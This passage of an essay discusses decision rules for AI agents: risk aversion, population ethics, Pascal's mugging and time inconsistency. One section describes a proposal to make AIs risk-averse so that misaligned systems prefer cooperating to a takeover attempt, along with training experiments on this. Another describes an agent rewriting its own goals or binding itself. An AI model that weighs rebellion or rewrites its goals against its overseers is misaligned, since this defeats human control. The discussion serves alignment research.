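The order of the two steps also matters in the earlier case where S would rescue a random 1,000 of the 200,000 people in danger. Each person has a 0.5% chance of rescue under S and a 1% chance under R. Applying r(p) = p² to each person's chance makes S worth 200,000 × 0.005² = 5 and R worth 200,000 × 0.01² = 20, while applying it to the total makes S worth 1,000 and R worth 20. Respect for people's caution is therefore no reason to pick S, since even very cautious people prefer the higher chance.

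The person-by-person method doesn't work for hypothetical people. Working out what a gamble is worth to Csaba requires knowing his welfare in every possible outcome, and he has none in outcomes where he never exists. One response is to treat non-existence as a welfare of zero, which Mogensen finds as incredible as saying that logic has a temperature. Another is to consider only people who are certain to exist. That is reasonable, but it makes people's attitudes to risk almost irrelevant to the distant future, where hardly anyone is certain to exist.

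A third response is to work out each person's prospects assuming their population exists, and then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen tests this on two gambles with three equally likely results.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, first gamble | 0 | 0 | never exists |
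| Csaba, second gamble | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second gamble differs from the first only by adding a life worth living for Csaba in the third result, yet it scores 4.56 and the first scores 6.67. Because this addition means the second and third results contain the same three people, the method treats them as one uncertain event and applies the risk function to it twice. Mogensen knows of no rule that respects individual attitudes in a fixed population and still gives sensible answers when the population can vary. A designer who wants an agent to be cautious about creating people will need another argument for that caution.

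### The difference one agent makes

The two square-root rules support opposite choices about L because they penalize different kinds of uncertainty. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two. An agent with *difference-making risk aversion* dislikes uncertainty about how much better the world will be than if the agent had done nothing, while an agent with *axiological* risk aversion dislikes uncertainty about how good the world will be overall.

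Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, who believes that preventing human extinction does the most good in expectation. But her $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of saving humanity, so she is tempted by a health charity as the safer option. It is safer only in that she can be more confident she achieved something. Humanity's survival is uncertain whatever Evie does, and donating to prevent extinction wouldn't make it more uncertain. Similarly, a rule that ignores very small probabilities favors the health charity only if it is applied to Evie's chance of making a difference, because that is the tiny probability, not the chance of extinction.

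Buchak's rule is just as sensitive to this distinction once the rest of the world is uncertain. Suppose that a separate coin flip decides whether 8 or 9 billion other people will be alive. With r(p) = p², the four options compare like this:

| Option | Rule applied to the agent's own contribution | Rule applied to total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| R | 20 | 1,010 |
| F | 2,000 | 2,000 |
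| L | 0.01 | 500 |

One coin flip is enough to raise R from 20 to slightly above S. When the agent considers only its own contribution, R's success is the best possible result, so the rule gives it very little weight. When the agent considers the whole world, adding 200,000 rescues to 8 billion people still leaves the total well below 9 billion. Success is then a middling result, and the rule weights it at close to its real probability.

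Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making risk aversion is incompatible with pure benevolence, which means caring only about how good the world is. One of their examples also uses a coin flip, and its numbers measure how good the world will be.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 25 |

Suppose the world starts at 0 or 10, with equal chances. Option A adds 10 either way, while B adds 25 if the world starts at 0 and nothing if it starts at 10. An agent that takes the square root of its own contribution gives A an average score of 3.2 and B 2.5, so it picks A. But A leaves the world at 10 or 20, and B leaves it at 10 or 25. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level, and more likely to reach 25. It is very hard to see how someone who cared only about the world could prefer A.

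They don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. A person may reasonably want a meaningful life, and a donor who nears death having achieved nothing may feel that something is missing. These reasons presumably don't apply to a hospital's allocation system.

### Many copies and many choices

The problem gets worse when several agents follow the same rule. In another example from Greaves and colleagues, Rio and Renzo can each save two people for certain while doing some small harm, or take an even chance of saving four or none. Their gambles are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both dislike risk in their own contributions, both choose the certain option, and together they save four people and do the harm twice. If both had gambled, they would also have been certain to save four people, but without doing any harm.

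This matters in practice for AI systems because a company can run many copies of the same model. A million copies of an agent might each face a choice between saving one person for certain and a 1% chance of saving 200. If each copy values an outcome by the square root of the number of people it saves itself, it scores the sure rescue at 1 and the gamble at 0.14. All the copies therefore choose the sure rescue, and together they save a million people.

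If all the copies gambled, and their gambles were independent, about 10,000 would succeed and save about 2 million people. The standard deviation of the number of successes is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.5, which corresponds to roughly 20,000 people saved. The total would have to fall 50 standard deviations below its average for the gambles to do worse than the sure rescues. By choosing the sure rescues, the copies avoid a risk that is large for each of them but negligible for the group, and about a million more people die as a result.

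The calculation depends on the gambles being independent, which designers can't take for granted. Copies of one model share its mistakes, and if they all misjudge the same drug, their gambles may fail together. In the extreme case, a thousand copies whose gambles always succeed or fail together face exactly the choice between S and R.

One remedy is to make each copy cautious about what all the copies achieve together. This prevents the waste, but Greaves and colleagues wonder why the group should be limited to any particular set of agents. If the group includes everyone whose actions affect the total, the agent again cares about the whole world.

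The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that makes many decisions. Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* considers a treatment that has an even chance of lowering a patient's well-being by 1 unit or raising it by 2. With the risk function r(p) = p², one treatment is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so a cautious doctor would not give it. But if the doctor treats 100 patients whose results are independent, the expected gain is 50 units and the chance of an overall loss is only 0.04%. Stefánsson argues that a planner who takes the long view should therefore judge each gamble along with the others that are likely to come up. With this risk function, as few as three such treatments are worth giving when judged together.

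By the same reasoning, an agent with r(p) = p² prefers a series of more than about 110 independent choices like R to an equally long series like S. For L, the threshold is about 110,000. A hospital system might well make 110 such choices but is unlikely to make 110,000. Stefánsson also assumes a fixed population, so his argument supports risky help for existing people better than it supports gambles on new people.

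Preferring surer payoffs also makes the agent's advice depend on how many decisions its planner considers at once, as Huemer's probability thresholds do. A designer can avoid this by using expected value for routine choices and reserving any caution for gambles that are too large or too closely linked to average out.

### Making AI systems cautious about resources

In June 2026, Elliott Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* that companies train AI systems to be risk-averse as a safety measure. The caution applies to resources the AI itself would control, such as money and computing power. The proposal does not address how to rank beneficiaries.

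The worry is an AI that ends up with goals its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. If it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and is risk-neutral about resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better deal. An AI whose utility levels off as it gets richer would accept much less. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a curve of the form

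u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. This utility never rises above 1, however much the AI owns. Suppose that α is 0.01, rebellion succeeds half the time, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. The AI then cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) is more than 0.5, where x is the payment. An x of $394 is enough, which works out at about 10 cents a day.

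Forethought chose this curve partly because the AI's caution stays the same as it gets richer. With a much larger α, the AI might prefer stealing $10 with near certainty to earning more with less certainty. With an α 10,000 times smaller, it is almost risk-neutral about $1,000, and keeping it loyal would mean paying about $3.94 million. The scheme fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid, so Forethought recommends it mainly for systems that come before the most powerful ones.

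Companies can't offer a model real gambles with enormous stakes, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over to enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers trained the model to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then offered it a safe option called "Cooperate" when the stakes were astronomically high.

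| Training method | How often the model chose "Cooperate" at high stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers | about 65% |
| Tie training | about 67% |
| Direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers | about 46% |

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude. The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. The training didn't significantly lower scores on a test of general knowledge. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals instead of retraining it, worked better on Meta's Llama than on Qwen or Google's Gemma.

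These shifts are impressive for such cheap training. But even with the best method, the model still declined to cooperate about a third of the time, which is a lot if one refusal means a rebellion. The model also only read descriptions of the choices, and Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment gives some reason to doubt that such preferences motivate a model's actions.

The caution also carried over partly to other goods, including lives saved, and this result matters more for the choice among S, R, F and L. Nobody proposes using a curve with α = 0.01 for human lives, and doing so would lead to terrible choices. An agent that used it would score R, a 1% chance of saving 200,000 people, at 0.01 and saving two people for certain at 0.0198, so it would save the two. Developers who train a model to be cautious about its own wealth should therefore check afterwards whether it has become more reluctant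 to take risks that could save lives.

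## Handling tiny chances of vast benefits

An agent that takes square roots, or weights risks in Buchak's way, still picks L once L offers enough lives, and whoever describes L can name any number. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who exploits this by demanding five dollars and threatening, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

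The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. 3↑↑↑↑3, with a fourth arrow, is vastly larger still.

Nobody would believe the stranger, but an agent that maximises expected value has to estimate how improbable the story is. A standard approach gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. If the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis is k bits long, the hypothesis starts with a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, or roughly one in a million for 20 bits. An extra arrow lengthens the program by only a few bits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while raising the number of lives beyond anything we could write out.

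Yudkowsky's sequel, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), shows that ordinary scepticism fails when the promised benefit is large enough. If the stranger offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), the agent can safely refuse if a full description of the stranger's powers and motives takes well over 332 bits, because 2⁻³³² is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the stranger offers to save a googolplex lives (a 1 followed by a googol zeros), the description would need more than a googol bits to offset the benefit, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

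An AI system that considers every hypothesis it can formulate will come up with such stories without the stranger. Its expected values may then never converge, because each wilder possibility can add more to the sum than the one before.

The stranger might also kill those people if the agent pays, but Yudkowsky argues that this possibility cancels the threat only if the two are exactly equally likely. If the stranger's words make one even slightly more likely than the other, the difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else. Liars also have good reason to exaggerate, so a bigger claim deserves less belief, but to solve the problem, belief would have to fall as fast as the number rises.

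### Why an existence weight doesn't help

If hypothetical people get any positive weight, however small, the stranger can make up for it by promising to create more of them. Giving them zero weight doesn't solve the problem either. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger offers to save people who already live inside his simulations. If they are real, they exist now and get full weight.

An agent that serves only the people now alive on Earth can still favour tiny chances of vast benefits, because those people's lives could be very long. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, calculate that a person who never aged, and kept the death rate of a 30-year-old American, would live for about 770 more years on average, compared with the usual 50 or so. If all of the roughly eight billion people alive are treated as 30-year-olds, a research project with a one-in-a-million chance of stopping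 ageing for all of them adds an expected 5.8 million years of life. S saves 1,000 people with 50 years left each, or 50,000 years. An agent with w = 0 that counts years therefore prefers the research by more than 100 to one.

Accidents limit how far anti-ageing treatment can extend a life. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it on a computer, might remove that limit. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that one very long simulation would dominate the calculation, because if it kept less than 99.9999% of its psychology from year to year, its distant future would matter too little to the original person. But an upload could be copied, and the copies could make more copies, until their number made up for their weakening psychological connection to the original person. If we add up the welfare of all the copies, even a small chance of this could account for nearly all of a living person's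 expected welfare.

Many people will refuse to add up copies in this way, but that gives them little protection, because the stranger's argument requires only some chance that the addition is right. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge in a note that their reasoning may look fanatical. They answer that agents who depart from expected utility are vulnerable to *money pumps*, series of trades that leave an agent certainly worse off.

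### Capping the total

A *bounded* utility function has a maximum that no number of lives can exceed. One example is

U = 1 − e^(−N/K),

where N is the number of good lives the world contains and K sets how quickly U approaches its maximum of 1. Forethought recommends a curve of this shape for an AI's own wealth.

However many lives the stranger promises, his offer is worth at most the remaining distance to 1, multiplied by the probability that he is telling the truth. S therefore beats every promise whose probability is below about 1,000 ÷ K. To keep S ahead of all one-in-a-million promises, K has to be just under a billion. But then a world with eight billion good lives is already at 99.97% of the maximum.

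This close to the cap, saving 2,000 people for certain is still twice as good as saving 1,000, but problems arise when the agent isn't sure how close to the cap it is. Suppose historical records show eight billion good lives so far, but there is a 1% chance that someone falsified them and the true figure is one billion. The agent can choose a policy that saves 2,000 people if the records are right or one that saves 1,000 people if they are false. The first policy saves 1,980 people in expectation and the second saves 10. But each life saved adds about 1,100 times as much utility if the true figure is one billion, so the second policy has more than five times the expected utility and the agent prefers it. The cap was supposed to keep improbable stories from dominating the agent's decisions, but here it causes one to dominate.

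This case is adapted from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), which describes a Utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory about the past. The paper also shows that the contents of distant galaxies can affect the choices of an agent with a bounded utility function. Suppose one option creates some lives if a galaxy beyond our reach is empty, which is extremely unlikely. The other creates a trillion times as many if that galaxy is full, which is a trillion times more likely. With suitable numbers, the agent doesn't rank the second option higher, because a full galaxy already brings total utility close to its upper bound.

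Capping the badness of bad lives is even less attractive. Beckstead and Thomas point out that further years of misery don't seem to matter less when there have already been many. Yet if the designer caps only the goodness of good lives, the stranger can go back to making threats.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. But the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it.

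Suppose an agent ignores any outcome with a probability below one in two million. L succeeds with a probability of one in a million, so the agent counts that outcome and values L at 10,000 expected lives. Now suppose the programmer splits that success into ten equally likely outcomes, such as ten possible dates on which the new lives might begin. Each has a probability of one in ten million, so the agent ignores all ten and values L at zero, even though only the description of L has changed. With a fine enough description, every outcome of every option falls below the threshold.

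Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix they call *tail discounting*. The agent orders an option's possible payoffs from worst to best, sets aside a small amount of probability at each end, and averages what remains. It uses the parts it set aside only to break ties. L's chance of producing at least ten billion lives is one in a million whether the programmer lists one date or ten, so both descriptions give the same result.

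If each slice is two in a million, L scores zero, S scores 1,000, and R and F score almost exactly 2,000. This improves on the square root and Buchak's rule, which both drastically reduced R's score to get rid of L.

Ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold produces a sharp cutoff. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold ranks no higher than creating a single life with a probability just above it. The agent can also still be swayed by long shots that barely clear the threshold, so a stranger whose story falls just short can succeed by making it slightly more credible. As with Huemer's thresholds, the results depend on how many choices the planner considers together.

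### Penalising claims of great influence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the forecast instead. Very few people can decide what happens to a vast number of others, so an agent should start out doubting that it is one of those few. *Pascal's Muggle* calls this a *leverage penalty*.

Suppose that at most ten people can share decisive responsibility for any event, and at most ten such events settle any one person's fate. Among X people, there are then at most 100X links between someone who decides and someone whose fate is decided. Anyone who decides the fate of all X people uses up X of these links, so at most 100 people can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore believe that

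P(I decide the fate of X people) ≤ 100 ÷ X.

Multiplying the probability limit by X gives at most 100 expected lives, however large X is. For L, the limit is one in 100 million, and at that probability L is worth a tenth of S. To accept the stated chance of one in a million, the agent would need evidence that is about 100 times more likely if the offer is genuine than if it isn't.

The objection is that some numbers are so large that no evidence could ever be enough. In Yudkowsky's story, the stranger tears open the sky. The agent is impressed but still won't believe that a googolplex lives are at stake, because the chance that its own neurons are misfiring will always be greater than one in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague explains dark energy with a few simple equations that fit all the data. The agent rejects them because, if they were true, our descendants could use dark energy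 to support a googolplex people, and people alive now would affect whether those descendants ever exist.

The agent's behaviour can be more sensible than its beliefs. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, seeing it raises the probability of honesty from 1/X to a billion/X. Multiplying by the X lives at stake gives a billion expected lives, so the agent hands over the five dollars. Its decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of X. Yudkowsky considers this an improvement but is still uneasy about an agent that pays while almost certain that doing so achieves nothing. He would rather it reconsidered its starting probabilities when something it thought practically impossible seems to happen, though he admits he can't specify exactly how.

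The penalty needs to be combined with a penalty on complex hypotheses. Otherwise the agent could assign a probability of 1/X to saving X people, 1/(X + 1) to saving X + 1 people, and so on. Each possibility would add one expected life, so the total would be infinite.

The penalty is mild for payoffs that could fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky estimates that the future might contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, which gives a starting probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ that we are among the early humans on whom it depends. Overcoming those odds takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around the room provides far more. Thornley's donation passes even without such evidence. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the limit is 10⁻¹⁵, and his donor claims to make only a 10⁻¹⁶ difference, so the penalty gives no reason to object to the donation.

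The formula counts people, so it does not cover a promise of a googolplex years to one living person. Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss an argument that might cover this case. If you were going to live that long, it would be remarkable to find yourself still in your first century. There is a similar argument about humanity's future, and they think a standard defence against that argument works less well here.

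### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory faces some problem. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you almost certainly die that night.

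There are three ways to respond:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the whole series. For any sure benefit, and any probability above zero, some finite prize is big enough to make the gamble better.
- A *timid* theory rejects a trade somewhere along the way. At that point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory approves of each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first.

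The proof starts with a sure benefit. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. A finite number of these drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble must be better than the sure benefit, which makes the theory reckless.

Beckstead and Thomas test timidity with a prize that is neither enormous nor likely, to answer the defense that a slight risk to an enormous prize is a serious matter. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but with a 1% failure rate, and in a failure it would save 999. The modified machine is clearly better. Another change raises the main figure to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number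 of people, and it saves nobody in a failure. Someone who holds a timid theory can prefer the original machine, but they then have to reject one of those changes.

| Rule | Response to the devil |
|---|---|
| Expected lives, with any fixed w above zero | Reckless |
| Square root of lives, or Buchak's rule without a cap on utility | Reckless, though the prizes must grow faster |
| Bounded utility | Timid |
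| Tail discounting | Timid, most severely near its threshold |
| Leverage penalty with expected lives | Reckless if it accepts the stated probabilities |
| Pairwise comparisons that run in a circle, settled by beatpath | Non-transitive |

The leverage penalty is unusual because it changes the agent's beliefs rather than its values. An agent that accepted the devil's probabilities would still make all 50,000 trades, so the penalty helps only where it gives the agent reason to doubt those probabilities.

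### The case for fanaticism

*Fanaticism* here means nearly the same as recklessness. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) considers whether to spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria, which is certain to succeed, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Expected value favours the research even if it has only a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives exist. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse.

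His case doesn't assume that agents should maximise expected value. Anyone who rejects fanaticism, he argues, must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their rankings. Events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt, will influence their choices. And they will often fail to rank options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

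Wilkinson also thinks we should put little trust in our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors are as willing to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as when the chance is 1 in 1,000,000. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

The main reply is that fanaticism violates principles that are at least as hard to give up. Consider a lottery with a half chance of saving 2 people, a quarter chance of saving 4, an eighth chance of saving 8, and so on without end. Each prize adds one expected life, so the total is infinite. But every prize is finite, so an agent that wins would always rather have a new ticket, which makes the ticket better than each of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas construct a lottery with this property for any reckless theory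 that respects the very plausible principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. Given similar assumptions, reckless agents must also prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit.

The timid theories they examine avoid both results. Still, nobody will ever run a lottery with infinitely many prizes, and a defender of fanaticism may accept giving strange advice about one. The argument from intuition is weak for the reason Wilkinson gives. I think a stronger consideration for a designer is that other people choose an AI system's inputs. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* observed that if infinitesimal threats can dominate your decisions, anyone can control you by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers. This makes fanaticism unsafe for a system that controls money and reads messages from strangers, even though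 a philosopher can be a fanatic fairly safely.

### Matching the remedy to the doubt

None of these remedies, as described so far, gives existing people priority. A designer whose doubt is about merely possible people could instead cap only the value of the lives that a choice adds. H added good lives would then count as B × (1 − e^(−H/B)), where B is the cap. With B at 100 million, F is still worth almost 2,000, while a one-in-a-million chance of new lives is worth at most 100, however many the stranger promises. Under a constant multiplier, the value of that chance would keep growing with the number promised.

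Such an agent would give up all future generations to save slightly more than 100 million people now alive. Some designers will find this about right, and others will be appalled. The cap also has to apply only to the agent's own contribution, because ordinary births would otherwise use it up within a year. That brings back the problems of difference-making, since a thousand copies of the agent would have a thousand separate caps.

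The leverage penalty gives a designer who disbelieves the stated probability a reason to lower it when the stakes are vast. Tail discounting is for a designer who believes the probability but doesn't want the agent to act on it. Comparing L with a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people now alive from certain death shows which doubt the designer has. S scores 1,000 throughout, assuming the agent has good evidence about the people in danger.

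| Rule | L | One-in-a-million chance of saving everyone alive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Cap of 100 million on added lives | 100 | 8,000 |
| Leverage penalty, with no evidence for the claim | At most 100 | At most 100 |
| Tail discounting, with slices of two in a million | 0 | 0 |

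## Keeping the rule consistent as people are born and die

More than 100 million people are born every year and tens of millions die, so an agent that favours existing people favours a slightly different group each year. This hardly matters if the agent only has to choose between S and L today, but it matters a great deal if the agent plans decades ahead, because it can foresee that it will later favour people it doesn't favour now. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (2010), Wei Dai argues that such an agent has a reason to rewrite its own goals.

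Dai compares three utility functions. Each scores a whole history of the world by adding up how well it satisfies people's preferences, but they include different people:

- U includes everyone who exists at any point in that history.
- U′ includes everyone who exists when the agent makes its decision.
- U″ includes everyone who existed at a fixed date, T₀.

An AI with U might replace us with people who are easier to satisfy. U′ removes that motive because it counts only people who exist when the agent decides, and the replacements don't exist yet. But an agent with U′ knows that in 2060 it will act for many people who aren't born yet, sometimes at the expense of the people it serves today. That conflicts with its current goals, so it has a reason to switch to U″ with T₀ set to today. After the switch, births and deaths will no longer change its goals.

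U′ is *time-inconsistent*, meaning the agent plans now to do something that it will reject under its later rule, even though it has learned nothing new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a wider family of such problems, in which each choice in a series seems to serve the agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

Switching to U″ makes the agent stable, but Dai doubts that a utilitarian would want the result, since one generation's preferences would govern the whole future. If T₀ is 2026, the agent will still be obeying people centuries after they die. A woman who wanted a forest left standing could keep it standing forever, whatever the people living beside it need. (Under U′, her wish stops counting when she dies, which gives the agent a reason to restrict future use of the land while she is alive.) If U″ counted welfare instead of preferences,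 the agent would have almost nobody left to care about by about 2150, because nearly everyone alive in 2026 would be dead unless medicine had improved enormously.

### Two groups and one resource

Suppose an agent will be able to use a resource in year 30 to give either 10 units of welfare to group A or 15 units to group B. Group A's members are alive in year 0, and group B's members will be born in year 10 whatever anyone does. Both groups will be alive in year 30. The agent counts only people who are alive when it chooses.

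In year 0 the AI prefers helping A, by 10 to 0. In year 30 it will prefer helping B, by 15 to 10. Its preference changes without new information, since B's future birth was already known in year 0. Suppose that in year 0 it can bind itself to help A, by editing its goals or signing a contract, but that doing so reduces A's benefit by 2 units.

| What the agent does | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no commitment and follows its rule in year 30 | 0 | 15 |
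| Pays 2 to bind itself | 8 | 0 |
| Keeps to its year-0 plan without binding itself | 10 | 0 |
| Pays 2 to bind itself, then pays 4 in year 30 to get out of it | −2 | 11 |

In year 0 the agent gives up part of A's payoff to bind itself to the plan, because it can't count on itself to keep to it otherwise. This leaves A with 8 units and B with nothing, which is worse for A and no better for B than if the agent kept to the plan without binding itself. The agent would give up as many as 10 units, at which point A gains nothing. With an existence weight of w, the limit is 10 − 15w units, or 8.5 at w = 0.1, and the agent gives up nothing once w reaches two-thirds.

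The last row shows what happens if the agent wrongly believes its commitment is permanent. In year 30 it will give up 4 units to escape, because 11 for B still beats 10 for A. Both groups end up worse off than if the agent had never tried to plan ahead.

One commenter on Dai's post objected that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself in this way. U′ and U″ are different functions, and "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes over time. A designer can remove the ambiguity by having the agent score each year of a history by the welfare of the people alive in that year. In year 0 such an agent already prefers to give B the 15 units, so it has no reason to bind itself. However, it counts everyone who will ever live, during the years they live, so it can raise its score by replacing people. U′ avoids replacement by scoring the future using today's list of people,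 but this also gives the agent a motive to keep that list from changing.

### People who will be born anyway

The conflict over A and B disappears if the agent gives full weight in year 0 to everyone who will exist whatever it does, as necessitarianism does and presentism does not. The agent then plans from the start to give B the 15 units, and in year 30 it does so. It won't pay anything for a commitment. (Since an agent with wide influence affects who is born, it would have to apply this to future people whoever they turn out to be.)

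The conflict returns if the agent's choice creates B. Suppose B will exist only if the agent builds a new town in year 10, and the town will be worth 3 units to A because it will supply nurses for A's old age. B's members will have lives worth living even without the resource.

| Plan | A's gain | B's gain from the resource |
|---|---|---|
| No town, resource to A | 10 | B never exists |
| Town, resource to A | 13 | 0 |
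| Town, resource to B | 3 | 15 |

In year 0, B's existence depends on the agent's choice, so an agent that gives such people no weight prefers to build the town and keep the resource for A. Once B's members are alive, their existence no longer depends on what the agent does, so it will give them the resource. If the agent doesn't foresee this, it will build the town expecting A to get 13 units, but A will get only 3.

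If it does foresee this, it can leave the town unbuilt, which is worth 10 to A, or use 2 units to bind itself before building, which is worth 11. So it creates B after making sure it will never help them. This is much like a couple having a child for free farm labour and signing away the child's inheritance before the birth.

Comparativism gives B full weight when both plans include the town, so the agent sees in year 0 that giving the resource to B is better than giving it to A, by 18 to 13. But the comparisons form a cycle, because building the town and helping A beats not building by 3 units, while not building beats building and helping B by 7. On a hard view, beatpath overrides the weakest reason, the 3-unit one, and the agent leaves the town unbuilt. It also has no reason to give anything up for a commitment. The drawback is that A goes without the nurses and B's members miss out on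 lives worth living.

### Four repairs

A designer who wants to keep some version of U′ has to deal with the motive for binding. The alternatives are to fix the list at a date of the designer's choosing, to forbid binding, to count everyone equally, or to serve existing people's considered wishes about the future. They treat the two cases differently:

| Repair | If B will be born anyway | If the agent decides whether to build the town |
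|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, year 0 | A gets 10 | Builds it, and A gets 13 |
| Admit people at birth and forbid binding | B gets 15 | Doesn't build it, and A gets 10 |
| Equal weights for all | B gets 15 | Builds it, and B gets 15 |
| Existing people's considered wishes | Depends on how much A cares about B | Depends on the same thing |

A fixed date at least saves the 2 units, since an agent whose list never changes doesn't need to guard against its later self. But it permanently excludes B, who is born ten years after the date. If the designer also fixes the preferences the rule uses, the rule can stop matching what even the people on the list want, because their preferences change. A commenter named LauraABJ pointed out that a heroin addict really prefers heroin to a normal life, at least while addicted.

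Admitting people at birth is fairer, and Stuart Armstrong suggested something similar in the same discussion. His AI would decide whether to industrialise a tribe based on what its members wanted beforehand, and would then serve whatever they came to want afterwards. Another commenter asked what would stop the AI from immediately rewriting itself to care only about people's present preferences. Armstrong conceded that his proposal didn't work as he had hoped.

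A ban on binding would settle that question, but such a ban is hard to define. The agent might be able to sell its claim to the resource in year 1 and spend the proceeds on A, who gains 8 units. That would have the same result as binding itself, without signing or rewriting anything. A ban broad enough to cover this sale might also stop the agent from building a hospital, because money spent on today's patients is no longer available for tomorrow's. The agent might also change who is on the list. One commenter pointed out that a person frozen in the hope of being revived has no current preferences, so an AI could freeze someone to save her life and then disregard her.

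Equal weights solve the problem because nobody's weight changes at birth. But they also bring back replacement and the long shot L, which the designer wanted an existence weight to avoid. Dai considered going further and counting everyone who could ever exist, an approach he attributed to Robin Hanson. But if the agent gives equal weight to every logically possible set of preferences, each set cancels out its exact opposite and the agent has no reason to do anything. Hanson replied that the agent would break the tie by creating the beings that existing ones would like to exist, and then satisfying them, so even this approach relies on what existing people want.

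### Whom coherent extrapolated volition consults

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people we wish we were. The AI would act where these improved wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. It would consult everyone alive at the start, including people who have never heard of AI, but not the dead or the unborn.

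Yudkowsky defends this choice on the grounds that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger vote than anyone else, and that consulting everyone gives people less reason to fight over the AI's starting goals. He expects the future to contain far more people than are alive now, perhaps octillions, and he values their lives. But he thinks some of the key decisions rightly belong to people now alive, because the minds that later rethink those decisions will grow out of ours.

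A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends the boundary as a *Schelling point*, an obvious choice that people can settle on without bargaining. If the living would, on reflection, want to consult the dead or animals, the AI can add them, though animals' improved wishes might be very strange. Young children and members of uncontacted tribes also have no power, but Arbital includes them because ignoring them would be unkind, their relatives might object, and they will be present in the future that the AI shapes.

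That last reason also applies to a child due next year. She will live in that future, and her parents will object if the AI ignores her. The argument for leaving her out is that she can't protest yet, which is also true of a newborn. One commenter on the Arbital page imagined a person named Evelyn, who has many children and wants to give weight to future generations. The commenter doubted that any group was the obvious one to consult.

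Unlike U″, the proposal lets the people it consults change the procedure. They could decide to give chimpanzees a say in the next round, for example, and could presumably do the same for each new generation. Yudkowsky wanted this flexibility because a self-modifying agent with a constant utility function won't let anyone correct it. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and suggests that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An agent that fixed its list of people and their preferences in 1800 would still be enforcing that disgust. Yudkowsky's AI would instead ask what those people would have wanted with more knowledge and more time to think.

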